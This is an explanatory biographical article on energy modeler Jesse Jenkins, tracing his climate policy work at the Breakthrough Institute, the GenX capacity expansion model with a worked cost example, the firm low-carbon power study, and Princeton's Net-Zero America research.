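# Jesse Jenkins: his career from climate policy analyst to Princeton energy modeler

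## Policy work in Oregon and at the Breakthrough Institute, 2006 to 2012

Jesse Jenkins is an American energy systems engineer and a tenured associate professor at Princeton University, where he heads the Zero-carbon Energy Systems Research and Optimization Laboratory (ZERO Lab). He and Nestor Sepulveda wrote GenX, an open-source model for planning electricity systems. He was also a lead author of Net-Zero America, a study of how the United States could balance its remaining greenhouse gas emissions with removals. According to his Canary Media author profile, he leads the REPEAT Project, which estimates the effects of federal energy and climate policies as they move through government. Before this work, he spent about six years in policy jobs.

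An energy systems model is a computer model of how a region produces, moves and uses energy, and analysts use it to compare possible futures. The user supplies assumptions about what each technology costs and how well it performs, and the engineering limits that keep a grid reliable. In the kind Jenkins builds, the computer searches for the cheapest system that stays within those limits, as he explained to Molly Seltzer (2019) in a Princeton interview. During his policy work he used simpler tools, mostly spreadsheets, budget tables and other people's model results.

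A carbon price is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide that a firm emits. A government can set the charge directly, as a tax, or use cap-and-trade, in which it limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit, lowers the limit each year and lets firms trade the permits. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply cut more than they have to and sell their spare permits to firms that would find it expensive. The market price of a permit is then the carbon price. Based on figures in *Fast, Clean, & Cheap* (Shellenberger, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2008), drawn from federal data, every $10 per ton adds roughly one cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal power, which would otherwise be about five cents.

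### Oregon, 2002 to 2008

Jenkins studied at the University of Oregon from 2002 to 2006 and earned a bachelor's degree in computer and information science and philosophy, according to his curriculum vitae. He told the podcaster Robert Bryce in 2022 that he had planned on software development "or something practical like that" until a professor there interested him in energy and climate. By the fall of 2005 he was a teaching assistant in a course on the ecological footprint of energy systems. He had also started a blog, WattHead, with posts dating back to that year. He told Seltzer that it had perhaps three readers at first.

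Jenkins's first job after college was as research and policy associate at Renewable Northwest, an advocacy group in Portland, from 2006 to 2008. He argued for renewable energy before the state utility commission and in the legislature, which in 2007 passed the Oregon Renewable Energy Act, requiring utilities to supply a rising share of renewable power. Fifteen years later, he told Bryce, an interviewer skeptical of wind power, that farmers, county commissioners and sheriffs from the wheat country of the Columbia basin had lobbied for the act because wind farms were paying for schools and sheriff's deputies. He credited this coalition more than anything he had done himself.

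### The Breakthrough Institute and its quarrels

In June 2008 Jenkins moved to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in Oakland, California. Its founders, Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, had first become notorious with their 2004 essay *The Death of Environmentalism* (Kysar 2008). They accepted that climate change was a grave threat but disagreed with the large environmental groups about the remedy. In a 2008 passage reprinted in The Dish's *Don't Control, Innovate!* (2008), they named the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund as the two most influential groups in Washington and called the groups' strategy of making fossil fuels more expensive "doomed to failure."

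The exchanges were often personal. Joe Romm, a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, accused the founders of writing like Republican shills, and one of Jenkins's posts was titled "Is Joe Romm an Energy Challenge Denier?" The journalist David Roberts, who had followed Jenkins since those days, later described him in Volts' *Jesse Jenkins on energy modeling* as "a scrupulously nice guy" who argues in good faith.

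Breakthrough had hired Jenkins to co-direct Breakthrough Generation, its summer fellowship for young people. An early Common Dreams biography, *Jesse Jenkins*, introduces him as an "analyst, activist and blogger." His role was vague at first. When Jenkins left in 2012, Nordhaus recalled that the founders had taken close to a year to realize that the institute should not be training organizers and that Jenkins should not be one. Jenkins had become the institute's lead energy analyst and its director of energy and climate policy.

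### The case for making clean energy cheap

Jenkins was lead author or co-author of the institute's policy framework, "Make Clean Energy Cheap," according to his biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Shellenberger and colleagues had set out the framework's reasoning in their law review essay a few months before he arrived.

They began with energy demand, which was about fifteen terawatts in 2007 and would need to reach about sixty by 2100 for everyone to live as the richest billion people did. They wanted that growth for the sake of the poor, so they thought the only acceptable way to cut emissions was to replace the energy sources. But the replacements cost too much. Solar power cost almost 26 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a carbon price would have had to reach about $220 a ton before solar could compete with coal. Wind needed a much lower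 carbon price, which they put at $12.89 a ton, although the generating costs they list imply something nearer $19.

That gap produced what they called a Gordian knot. At $7 to $12 a ton, firms would make the cheapest cuts available, such as improving efficiency or replacing coal plants with gas plants, rather than adopt solar power or carbon capture. At a price high enough to bring in those technologies, voters would revolt. In a March 2006 poll, 81 percent of Americans opposed higher taxes on electricity. Shellenberger and colleagues proposed lowering the cost of clean energy itself through large public investment in innovation and infrastructure. They still wanted a carbon price, but chiefly for its revenue, since they thought a permit auction could raise between $30 billion and $250 billion a year to pay for the program.

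Most economists start instead with a carbon price, because it affects every decision, including how much energy to use, and lets each firm find its own cheapest way to cut emissions. Research funding does neither, and officials may back the wrong technology. In NRDC's *"A Manifesto for a New Environmentalism" Misses the Mark*, David Hawkins argued that private companies seeking profit would do nearly all the spending on energy, and that a schedule of declining emissions caps would redirect that money faster than any government program could. A friendlier critic wrote in Discover's *My Critique of Nordhaus and Shellenberger* that the pair were largely right but less revolutionary than they thought.

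Breakthrough answered the economists that voters would reject a carbon price high enough to be effective. Jenkins analyzed that political limit formally in a 2014 paper. Against Hawkins, the institute could cite Europe, where permits had regularly traded above $30 a ton but, in its judgment, had prompted little innovation. However, the European market had opened only in 2005, and a few years of prices are weak evidence about investments that last for decades. The two positions were also easier to combine than the tone of the debate suggested, because auctioning permits under a cap could fund the research. Much of the dispute was over which policy to prioritize in a Congress that would pass only so much.

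### The Waxman-Markey analysis, 2009

On May 15, 2009, Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill of nearly a thousand pages centered on a cap-and-trade program. Its stated goal was to cut national emissions 20 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050. Breakthrough published twenty analyses of the bill as it changed, and Jenkins wrote at least nine of them.

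The one that drew the most attention concerned offsets. An offset is a credit for cutting emissions outside the cap, for example in a forest or at a factory abroad. A capped firm can buy offsets instead of cutting its own emissions. The bill allowed up to two billion tons of offsets a year, about a third of all emissions under the cap. Up to one billion tons could come from abroad, or 1.5 billion if domestic supply ran short.

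The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 4* (2009) added the offsets the bill would permit to each year's cap and compared the total with a forecast of emissions under business as usual. Because firms could save unused permits, any surplus carried forward. With one billion tons of foreign offsets a year, national emissions could legally keep growing at their usual rate until 2025, and with 1.5 billion they could do so until 2030. If firms used the full two billion tons, emissions in the capped sectors could grow until 2037. The institute stated plainly that these were legal maximums, not projections, but it ended the paper by asking where the cap in "cap and trade" had gone, which made that distinction easy to forget.

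Romm attacked that weakness in Grist's *Do the 2 billion offsets allowed in Waxman-Markey gut the emissions targets*. He wrote that what mattered was how many offsets firms would find worth buying. Foreign credits had averaged about $25 a ton in 2008, when European firms used only about 80 million tons of them. He expected efficiency, biomass and a switch from coal to gas to supply plenty of cuts at around $15 a ton. At those prices, he doubted firms would use even 150 million tons of offsets in 2020.

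The Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, analyzed the bill's first draft and found that capped firms would use every foreign offset the law allowed, in every year, and that without them the permit price would rise 96 percent. That result favored Breakthrough. The EPA also found that the use of domestic offsets would never come near its limit, which favored Romm. But the whole argument depended on the supply of foreign offsets, and nobody had a good estimate of it. Another critic of the bill complained in River Resource Hub's *Offsets and the Truthy Targets of Waxman-Markey* that the agency had simply assumed cheap foreign offsets would be available.

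Jenkins and his colleagues then repeated their calculations using official projections of offset use instead of the legal limits. Firms could continue business as usual through 2017 under the Congressional Budget Office's projections and through 2027 under the EPA's, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Analysis of Waxman-Markey ACES Climate Bill*. This claim is better founded than the one about 2037, and still damaging. They published the work quickly, and it had errors. In June Jenkins corrected one post after John Larson of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, spotted a mistake in its data.

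A cap loosened by offsets could still help the climate if each offset represented a real cut elsewhere, but many did not. Legal Planet's *Offsets and Waxman Markey* (2009) reported that the Stanford professors Michael Wara and David Victor estimated that between a third and a half of the credits Europe had accepted were for cuts that were not real or would have happened anyway. Breakthrough cited a Stanford range of a third to two thirds. Legal Planet also explained that the offsets stayed in the bill because they kept the price down and no bill was likely to pass without them.

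The other findings reflected the institute's interest in innovation. At $15 a ton, clean energy technology would receive about $9 billion of more than $70 billion in yearly permit value, and research only about $1 billion, one fifteenth of what President Obama had proposed. The bill's renewable electricity standard would require 8 to 11.5 percent of generation to be renewable by 2020, when federal forecasters expected 10 percent without the standard.

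The House passed the bill in June 2009 but the Senate never voted on it, so nobody can check these figures against actual results. Later modeling is consistent with Breakthrough's main complaint, though for a different reason. *Would Cap and Trade Have Increased US Emissions*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an estimate that the bill would have cut emissions 13.6 percent by 2020, not counting offsets. That is over two percentage points less than the cut the same researchers expected without the bill, partly because cuts from other policies would have lowered the permit price and let emissions rise elsewhere.

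### *Beyond Boom and Bust* and the Senate, 2012

After cap-and-trade failed, federal support for clean energy consisted largely of subsidies, many of them temporary. *Beyond Boom & Bust* (2012), by Jenkins, Muro and colleagues from Breakthrough, the Brookings Institution and the World Resources Institute, tallied this support across 92 federal programs from 2009 to 2014. It took the cost of tax breaks from official estimates and direct spending from agency budgets. For future years, it used government projections where they existed and extended past budget ratios where they did not. It counted loan programs only at the sum Congress had set aside for expected losses, about $10 billion, although the loans totaled around $50 billion.

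| Federal clean technology spending, $ billion | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 stimulus law | 25.0 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Other programs | 19.3 | 24.3 | 22.2 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Total | 44.3 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 16.1 | 13.6 | 11.0 |

The six-year total was $150.7 billion, up from $44 billion for 2002 to 2008. Nearly three quarters of the $150.7 billion went to deploying existing technology, and the largest single item was a set of tax breaks for ethanol and other biofuels. Seventy percent of the programs were due to expire by the end of 2014. Like the 2037 date for Waxman-Markey, the fall to $11 billion reflects what the law allowed, not a forecast of what Congress would do. Congress did renew the wind tax credit in January 2013.

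Jenkins and colleagues wanted subsidies to shrink as a technology gets cheaper and end once it can compete or has stopped improving, rather than simply be extended. They also wanted research spending to triple.

Jenkins made this case to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on May 22, 2012, testifying alongside Norman Augustine, the retired head of Lockheed Martin, and Ethan Zindler of Bloomberg New Energy Finance. He began his testimony, recorded in *Senate Hearing 112-536*, by saying that people pay extra for a new drug or gadget because it does something new. A kilowatt-hour is the same whatever its source, so a new energy technology must compete on price from its first day against fossil fuels, which have a century's head start. He argued that government therefore has to do more in energy than in other industries, by creating early demand and making sure that costs keep falling.

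Jenkins had evidence that solar and wind costs could fall. The average cost of a solar installation had dropped by more than half between 2007 and 2011, and wind turbine costs had dropped by 27 percent between 2008 and 2011. But he criticized the existing subsidies. The wind tax credit had paid the same amount per unit of power, after inflation, since 1992, which gave no clear reward for cutting costs. Renewable standards, like the one he had worked for in Oregon five years earlier, tended to favor whichever qualifying source was cheapest at the time and could shut out technologies with more room to improve. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Mr. Jenkins Goes to Washington*, he asked for at least $15 billion a year for energy research, development and demonstration, and presented the federal role in developing shale gas extraction as a "parable" for what government could do.

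That same week the institute announced that he was leaving for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study innovation in manufacturing. In 2019 he gave Seltzer a broader reason. Policymakers had kept asking him about their technological options, and he could find no good answer to some of those questions in the best research available.

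## MIT, Harvard and the GenX model, 2012 to 2019

Jenkins arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012 with a National Science Foundation fellowship and a research job on Production in the Innovation Economy, a study of how American firms turn inventions into manufactured goods. He contributed to a chapter of the resulting book. After a year he moved to Utility of the Future, a study at the MIT Energy Initiative, and stayed with it until 2017. According to his curriculum vitae, he studied for a master's degree in technology and policy from 2012 to 2014 and a doctorate in engineering systems from 2014 to 2018. His doctoral adviser was Ignacio Pérez-Arriaga, a specialist in electricity regulation.

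### Two theses on local grids

Both of his theses concern distributed energy resources, which are small generators, batteries and flexible loads connected to local distribution grids. A regulator usually sets the revenue of the utility that owns the local wires in advance, based on a forecast of costs. Rooftop solar and electric cars make those costs harder to forecast, and the utility knows them better than the regulator does. In his master's thesis, Jenkins proposed a way to set the revenue despite these problems. The regulator uses a computer model of an efficient network as the benchmark and offers the utility a menu of contracts for sharing savings and overruns with its customers. The regulator then corrects the allowed revenue if grid use departs from the forecast. Jenkins concluded that, with these tools combined, the utility could still gain by cutting costs even when the forecast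 was wrong.

In his doctoral dissertation, Jenkins studied when it makes economic sense to put resources such as solar panels and batteries close to customers. A rooftop panel costs more per kilowatt than the same panel in a large solar farm, but it may reduce losses on the wires or postpone an upgrade to them. Planning models had mostly left out local grids, so they could not compare the higher cost with these savings. Jenkins developed a way to include local grids, in which the analyst simulates representative networks in detail, fits simple curves to the losses and upgrade costs, and adds the curves to the planning model. Whether local resources are worthwhile varies from place to place, because a battery on an overloaded line saves more than one on a line with spare capacity. *Utility of the Future* (2016), for which Jenkins was lead author of three chapters, likewise concluded that economies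 of scale still matter and that small-scale solar and storage are not worthwhile everywhere.

### Carbon pricing under political limits

As a master's student, Jenkins also returned to the Breakthrough Institute's old argument with economists. In *Political economy constraints on carbon pricing policies*, Jenkins (2014) asked how high a carbon price voters and industry would tolerate. Owners of coal mines and power plants stand to lose a great deal, so they fight carbon pricing hard. Households pay now, while most of the benefit goes to later generations and other countries. Each country also gains by leaving the cost to others.

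He quantified this in *Real-World Barriers to Carbon Pricing*, a summary he wrote for his former employer, the Breakthrough Institute. Surveys suggested that American households would pay $80 to $200 a year to combat climate change. The average household accounts for about 34 tons of carbon dioxide a year, with state averages running from 25 to 48. This implied a tolerable carbon price of roughly $2 to $8 a ton, while estimates of the damage from each ton ranged from about $15 to $150. Because a price that low would leave most of the problem in place, he recommended a mix of policies that would each be second-best in theory but could do better in practice.

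The calculation treats the whole carbon charge as a loss to the household. If the government returned the revenue as a rebate, the same household might accept a higher price, although voters do not always count a rebate against their bills. Jenkins and Karplus addressed part of this problem in a 2016 working paper. Using a simple model of the energy sector, they limited either the carbon price or the losses to consumers and producers, then looked for the best combination of carbon price, clean energy subsidy and direct payments. Adding subsidies or payments made a constrained carbon price considerably more effective. This is close to what Breakthrough had wanted in 2008, a modest carbon price alongside public spending on clean energy, but the paper supported it with a formal economic argument.

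### How GenX works

A capacity expansion model finds the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and lines to build and run within given limits. Utilities have long used such models for planning. Jenkins and Sepulveda (2017) argued in *Enhanced Decision Support for a Changing Electricity Landscape* that conventional models were no longer good enough. Many group the year's hours into a few blocks and lose their order, which matters for batteries because they have to charge before they can discharge. Many also ignore the time and cost of starting a power plant, or leave out the grid.

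Jenkins and Nestor Sepulveda, a graduate student in nuclear engineering, contributed equally to the new model, GenX. No computer could solve a realistic problem with every detail included, so they let the user choose how much detail to include for time, plant operation and networks.

GenX solves for two kinds of decision variables. The investment variables are how much capacity of each resource to build or retire in each zone, and any additions to the transmission lines. The operating variables, set for each hour of usually one full future year (8,760 hours), include how much each plant produces, how many units are running, how much each battery charges or discharges, how much power crosses each line and how much demand goes unserved. GenX solves for both kinds together because the value of a plant depends on how often it would run.

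With a single zone and one type of storage, a simplified version of the objective is:

**Minimize: Σ F(y)·K(y) + Σ V(y)·g(y,t) + Σ P·u(t)**

K(y) is the capacity of resource y in megawatts, and F(y) is its yearly fixed cost per megawatt, including the annual share of its construction cost. V(y) is the fuel and other running cost per megawatt-hour, and g(y,t) is output in hour t. The last term charges a high price P for unserved demand u(t). The full objective adds the costs of starting plants, expanding lines and falling short on reserves, the spare capacity held for sudden failures. The solution must satisfy these constraints:

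| Constraint | Simplified form |
|---|---|
| Supply equals demand D(t) in every hour | Σ g(y,t) + d(t) − c(t) + u(t) = D(t) |
| Output stays within available capacity | g(y,t) ≤ a(y,t)·K(y) |
| Stored energy carries over from hour to hour | s(t) = s(t−1) + η·c(t) − d(t)/η |
| Stored energy stays within the size of the store | 0 ≤ s(t) ≤ H·K(storage) |
| Annual emissions stay under the cap | Σ e(y)·g(y,t) ≤ E·Σ D(t) |

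Here a(y,t) is the share of capacity available in that hour, which for solar is zero at night. Storage charges by c(t) and discharges by d(t), each limited by its power capacity. It loses some energy each way, as set by the efficiency η. H is the number of hours storage can run at full power. Each resource emits e(y) tons per megawatt-hour, and E is the permitted average for the system.

Unit commitment, the choice of which plants to have running, requires whole numbers because each unit is either on or off. The number of units running equals the number running an hour earlier, plus those started, minus those stopped, and each start adds a start-up cost. A running unit must stay above its minimum output, can change its output only at a limited rate, and must stay on for a minimum time after starting. GenX groups identical units and counts them together, which is much faster than tracking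 each one but assumes that all running units in a group produce the same amount.

When there are several zones, supply must equal demand in each one after counting the power that flows in and out. The simplest setting limits each flow to the capacity of the line, and a more exact one also makes the flows follow an approximation of the physical laws of a grid. The emissions cap can apply to each zone separately or, to imitate permit trading, to all of them together.

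Jenkins and Sepulveda wrote the model from the viewpoint of a single planner who, in its standard form, knows the year's demand and weather in advance. Real investors know neither, and they face local opposition, which the model reflects only if the user limits what can be built in a zone. The 2017 version also modeled only one future year at a time. To show the path to that year, the user had to run it repeatedly and feed each result into the next run.

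### A worked example

Suppose a small system needs 100 megawatts (MW) in every hour, with 4,380 day hours and 4,380 night hours a year. All the figures are invented.

| Resource | Fixed cost per MW per year | Running cost per MWh | Availability | Emissions per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $60,000 | $0 | Half of capacity by day | 0 |
| Gas | $80,000 | $40 | Always | 0.4 t |
| Firm clean power | $500,000 | $10 | Always | 0 |

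With no emissions cap, a megawatt of solar produces 2,190 megawatt-hours a year and saves $87,600 in gas costs, more than its $60,000 annual cost. It therefore pays to build 200 MW of solar, enough to meet all daytime demand. The system still needs 100 MW of gas for the night. Each year, solar costs $12 million, the gas plants cost $8 million and running them costs $17.52 million, for a total of $37.52 million. The system emits 175,200 tons a year.

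If the cap is zero and storage is not allowed, only firm clean power can meet demand at night, so the system needs 100 MW of it. Once those plants exist, a megawatt of solar saves only their $10 running cost, or $21,900 a year, which is less than the solar costs. The cheapest system therefore has no solar and costs $58.76 million.

The extra $21.24 million comes to about $121 per ton avoided. Below that carbon price, the gas and solar system remains the cheapest. A price of $8 a ton, the most Jenkins thought American households might accept, would raise the running cost of gas by $3.20 per megawatt-hour and would not change what gets built.

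Storage could reverse the zero-carbon result. If storage lost no energy, 400 MW of solar, costing $24 million a year, could meet demand by day and charge the batteries for the night. With twelve-hour nights, the batteries would have to hold 1,200 megawatt-hours. This system would be cheaper than firm power if the storage cost less than $34.76 million a year, or about $29,000 a year per megawatt-hour of capacity. But to get through one day without sun, the batteries would have to supply power for 36 hours. That would take three times as much storage, most of which would sit unused on ordinary days.

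### The 2018 study of firm power

Jenkins's best-known work from MIT addresses the same problem at the scale of real grids. It began with Sepulveda's master's thesis, in which nuclear power repeatedly appeared in the cheapest low-carbon systems even though American nuclear projects were running far over budget. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Firm low-carbon energy resources* (2018), Jenkins recalled wondering whether nuclear itself was essential or was one example of a broader class. He and his colleagues called that class firm low-carbon resources, meaning low-carbon power sources that can run whenever and for as long as needed.

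In *The Role of Firm Low-Carbon Electricity Resources in Deep Decarbonization* (2018), Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues used GenX to compare electricity systems that could build firm resources with systems that could not. The firm resources were nuclear, gas plants with carbon capture, and plants burning biomass or biogas. Both kinds of system could use wind, solar and lithium-ion batteries that run for four or six hours. The study covered a northern region modeled on New England and a southern one modeled on Texas, which has better wind and sun. For each region, it combined 19 sets of cost and availability assumptions with seven emissions limits, from 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (the 2017 US average was about 437) down to zero. This made 532 core cases. Another 380 tested flexible demand and a transmission link between the regions, for a total of 912.

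In the zero-emission cases, having firm resources available lowered the cost of electricity by 10 to 62 percent. The savings were small under looser emissions limits and grew quickly as the limits approached zero. Without firm resources, the system had to be big enough to meet demand during the worst stretches of weak wind and sun, and most of it was surplus the rest of the time.

| Zero-emission systems | Firm resources allowed | Firm resources excluded |
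|---|---|---|
| Total capacity, as a multiple of peak demand | 1.3 to 2.6 | 5 to 8 |
| Battery energy capacity, GWh | 29 to 380 | 320 to 1,160 |
| Wasted wind and solar output, as a share of annual demand | 0 to 14% | 60 to 130% |

Flexible demand and new transmission lines reduced the extra cost of excluding firm power but did not eliminate it. Even when customers could delay a fifth of demand by up to six hours and would cut up to a quarter of it at high prices, excluding firm power raised costs by at least 30 percent in the south and 74 percent in the north. With a free and lossless line between the regions, it still raised costs by at least 35 percent.

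An optimization model can leave out any option it does not need, so allowing firm resources could never have raised the cost. The size of the saving matters more, and it depends on the assumptions. Sepulveda and colleagues tested their conclusion under unfavorable assumptions, and firm power still reduced costs when they left nuclear at $7,000 a kilowatt and cut the price of batteries by about three quarters. They tested longer-lasting storage less thoroughly. They included it in supplementary tests but did not model cheap storage that could run for days, which they acknowledged could lower the cost of systems built on wind and solar.

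The study also warned against planning for interim targets. Gas plants that capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide are useful under a moderate limit, but the 10 percent they still emit becomes a problem as the limit approaches zero. A utility could build such plants to meet a 2030 goal and then have to retire them early.

### The case for all-renewable systems

Researchers who model energy systems running entirely on renewables dispute the idea that firm power is necessary. Breyer, Khalili and colleagues (2022) reviewed their field in *On the History and Future of 100% Renewable Energy Systems Research* and reported that most of its studies find such systems feasible worldwide at low cost. These systems rely heavily on sector coupling, which links electricity to heating, transport and industry, so surplus solar power can make hydrogen or synthetic fuel, charge cars or heat water. Much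 of the output that Sepulveda and colleagues counted as waste would then be used.

Jenkins had replied to a simpler version of this argument in 2018, when he called wind, solar and batteries "weak substitutes at best" for firm power. That reply does not settle the question for hydrogen, which can be stored for months. But under the 2018 study's definition, storage that could run for several days or more could already count as a firm resource if it became cheap enough. An all-renewable system that burns stored hydrogen in a windless week would therefore also have firm power, and the disagreement is mostly about what will supply it most cheaply.

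Results from later studies differ by country. *Role of hydrogen in decarbonizing China's electricity and hard-to-abate sectors* (2024) found that hydrogen lowers the cost of a zero-emission grid in China, where storing it for long periods reduces wasted wind and solar output. Hydrogen mattered little in India, because solar output varies less between seasons. *A multi-model framework for identifying affordable low-carbon electricity pathways for India* (2026) found that allowing new nuclear plants and pumped hydro, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, cut the country's need for battery capacity by 38 percent.

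*Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (2026) compared eight models and found nuclear power declining by 2050, with little economic case for new reactors. This counts against new nuclear plants in the region more than against Jenkins's case for firm power, because Norway and Sweden have a great deal of hydropower, and Sepulveda and colleagues class hydropower with large reservoirs as firm.

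### Harvard, and GenX since 2019

By the time the study appeared in September 2018, Jenkins had moved to Harvard, where he held a one-year postdoctoral fellowship at the Kennedy School and the Center for the Environment. California's legislature had just passed a bill requiring carbon-free electricity by the end of 2045. The bill allowed any "zero-carbon resources," which could include nuclear power and carbon capture. Jenkins approved, and told MIT Technology Review that such laws should be flexible enough to use whatever technologies become available (*How California could affordably reach 100 percent clean electricity*, 2018). In February 2019 he testified on a climate bill before a New York State Senate committee, and later that year he joined the Princeton faculty.

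According to the GenX documentation, Jenkins's ZERO Lab at Princeton and a team at the MIT Energy Initiative now maintain the model jointly. The developers released the code as open source, so anyone can inspect or change the equations. GenX is no longer limited to a single future year and can plan several stages of investment, either with full knowledge of later stages or one stage at a time without looking ahead. The second option is faster and arguably closer to how utilities behave.

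Speed has remained the main technical obstacle, since every added zone or hour enlarges the problem. In 2023, Jenkins and several colleagues published one remedy, based on Benders decomposition. One part of the program selects what to build. Other parts calculate in parallel the cost of running that system in different periods of the year and the savings from adding capacity. The first part then revises the plan, and the cycle repeats until further changes would save almost nothing. Early plans can swing from one extreme to another, which slows the search. In a 2024 preprint, Filippo Pecci and Jenkins added regularization, which steers the search toward more moderate plans so that it settles sooner.

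As of August 2026, the MIT Energy Initiative was offering GenX's code and documentation on GitHub and inviting people to become beta users. It also listed a feature that searches for alternative power systems that cost only slightly more than the cheapest one. A planner can use it to find out, for example, whether avoiding an unpopular power line would add much to the cost.

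## Princeton, the ZERO Lab and Net-Zero America, from 2019

Jenkins joined Princeton in 2019 as an assistant professor. He split his time between the university's energy research institute, the Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, and its mechanical and aerospace engineering department, and he founded the ZERO Lab. His September 2024 CV lists 13 doctoral students (some co-advised), four postdoctoral researchers and four professional staff.

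The ZERO Lab runs three programs. One develops modeling tools, including GenX. A second evaluates new technologies, such as advanced geothermal plants and fusion reactors, by adding them to a model of a future grid and working out how cheap or flexible they would have to be to succeed. The third applies the models to policy and includes Net-Zero America and the REPEAT Project.

Princeton promoted Jenkins to associate professor with tenure on July 1, 2025, according to the Andlinger Center's *Jesse Jenkins and Egemen Kolemen earn promotions* (2025). The engineering school also gave him a $50,000 award for junior faculty that year.

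### How Net-Zero America worked

By 2020 many governments and companies had promised to reach net-zero emissions, but few studies showed what the United States would have to build, and where. *Net-Zero America* (Larson, Greig and colleagues, 2021) described five ways for the country to get there by 2050. Jenkins led the study with Eric Larson, a Princeton research engineer, and Chris Greig, who had spent 25 years in the resources and energy industries. They released an interim report in December 2020 and the final one in October 2021.

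The team started with federal projections through 2050 of activities that use energy, such as miles driven and homes heated. It then chose the equipment that would meet those needs and set how quickly new equipment, such as electric cars, would replace the old. A model called EnergyPATHWAYS tracked this replacement and calculated how much electricity and fuel the country would use. A second model, RIO, found the cheapest way to supply that energy while bringing emissions to net zero. The consulting firm Evolved Energy Research developed both models, so the study did not depend on GenX.

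RIO divided the lower 48 states into only 14 regions. To place wind and solar farms within those regions, the researchers identified candidate sites, used the cheapest first, and mapped the results at a resolution of four kilometers. They drew new power lines along existing routes. Each map shows one of many possible layouts. The researchers used the maps to estimate land use, investment, jobs and deaths from air pollution for states and smaller areas.

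All five pathways provide the same energy services. Two assume slower adoption of electric vehicles and heating, and one of those also allows more biomass. The other three assume rapid electrification but differ in what the model can build. One has few restrictions, another can add only about 35 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar a year, and the last must run entirely on renewable energy by 2050, without nuclear power or underground carbon storage.

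| Rapid electrification pathways in 2050 | Few restrictions | Limited wind and solar | All renewable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, GW | 1,670 | 670 | 3,070 |
| Large-scale solar, GW | 1,500 | 640 | 2,750 |
| Transmission, compared with 2020 | 3.1 times | 2 times | 5.1 times |
| Area of wind farms, thousand km² | 551 | 244 | 1,003 |
| Area of solar farms, thousand km² | 38 | 14 | 61 |
| Carbon dioxide stored underground, billion tons a year | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 |

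The pathway that limits wind and solar instead needs about 260 GW of new nuclear capacity and more than 300 gas plants with carbon capture. Every pathway also keeps between 500 and 1,000 GW of firm capacity, roughly what the country has now. Even the all-renewable pathway includes about 590 GW of new gas turbines, which burn only synthetic gas by 2050.

The pathways are more alike in the 2020s. Nearly all coal plants close by 2030, high-voltage transmission capacity grows by about 60 percent, and developers add between 414 and 739 GW of wind and solar. The country invests at least $2.5 trillion more over the decade than it otherwise would. Annual energy spending still rises by less than 3 percent, because consumers repay the investment over many years and buy less fuel. Larson and colleagues estimated that cleaner air would prevent 40,000 to 45,000 premature deaths in the 2020s.

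The employment estimates changed more. The final summary gave a net gain of 300,000 to 600,000 energy jobs by 2030. Jenkins had earlier estimated 500,000 to one million, according to Transport Topics' *Getting US to Zero Carbon May Cost $2.5 Trillion by 2030*. A commentary he led in November 2021 gave 300,000 to 900,000.

### Could the country build it?

The cost comparison depends heavily on fuel prices. Over 30 years, the net-zero pathways cost $26 trillion to $28 trillion in present value, compared with $22 trillion with no new policies. But the $22 trillion figure is based on low oil and gas prices, and it rises to $29 trillion under the federal government's standard price forecast. Higher prices would also raise the cost of the net-zero pathways, since most of them still use some oil and gas.

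RIO also assumes that investors know the future and respond to it immediately. Larson and colleagues acknowledged that this hides much of the difficulty of raising money for risky projects. Another favorable assumption is that forests and soils, which absorb about 0.7 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, will absorb 0.85 billion by 2050. That would take a large program of forest and farm management, and absorption could instead fall to 0.3 billion as forests mature.

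Land use has drawn the most public opposition. In the pathway with few restrictions, wind farms extend over an area about the size of mainland France. Turbines and their equipment occupy only 1 percent of it, and farming can continue on most of the rest, but people would still see the turbines. Robert Bryce, the wind skeptic who interviewed Jenkins in 2022, keeps a list of local governments that have rejected or restricted wind and solar projects, which he treats as evidence that rural communities will not accept building on this scale. That objection is stronger for wind than for solar, because the study's all-renewable pathway uses 90 percent of the candidate wind sites but only 6 percent of the solar sites. There would be few alternative wind sites if communities refused.

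Jenkins, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Mission net-zero America*, had already named public opposition as one of four ways the transition could fail, along with building too slowly, raising too little capital and neglecting fossil fuel workers. They noted that in 2020 developers applied to connect 225 GW of wind and solar to the grid but completed only 25 GW, and canceled four times as many projects as they finished. They proposed a federal agency, which Congress has not created, to choose suitable regions with local consent, approve sites in advance and pay grants to host communities.

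The 2030 targets required developers to add an average of 38 to 67 GW of wind and solar a year. In 2024 they added about 35 GW of large-scale projects, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Only about 5 GW of that was wind. The total was a record but still below the target range, and the totals for the two previous years were much lower. In the study, nearly all coal plants close by 2030, but they still generated about 15 percent of US electricity in 2024.

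### Why annual matching can leave emissions in place

The lab's other prominent work of this period concerns companies that say they run on clean power. In 2021, large American buyers contracted for 11 GW of new renewable capacity, equal to about a third of what the country added. Most of them used annual matching, in which a company buys as much clean electricity over a year as it consumes, regardless of the hour.

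Suppose a factory uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour, or 240 MWh a day. It buys the output of a solar farm that produces 20 MWh in each of 12 daylight hours, also 240 MWh a day. Under annual accounting, the factory runs on 100 percent clean power. Under hourly accounting, the figure is 50 percent, because the factory draws 120 MWh from the grid at night. If gas plants supply that power at 0.4 tons per MWh, they emit 48 tons. The surplus solar power could cancel those emissions by displacing gas during the day, but it cancels none of them if it displaces another solar farm that someone else would have built.

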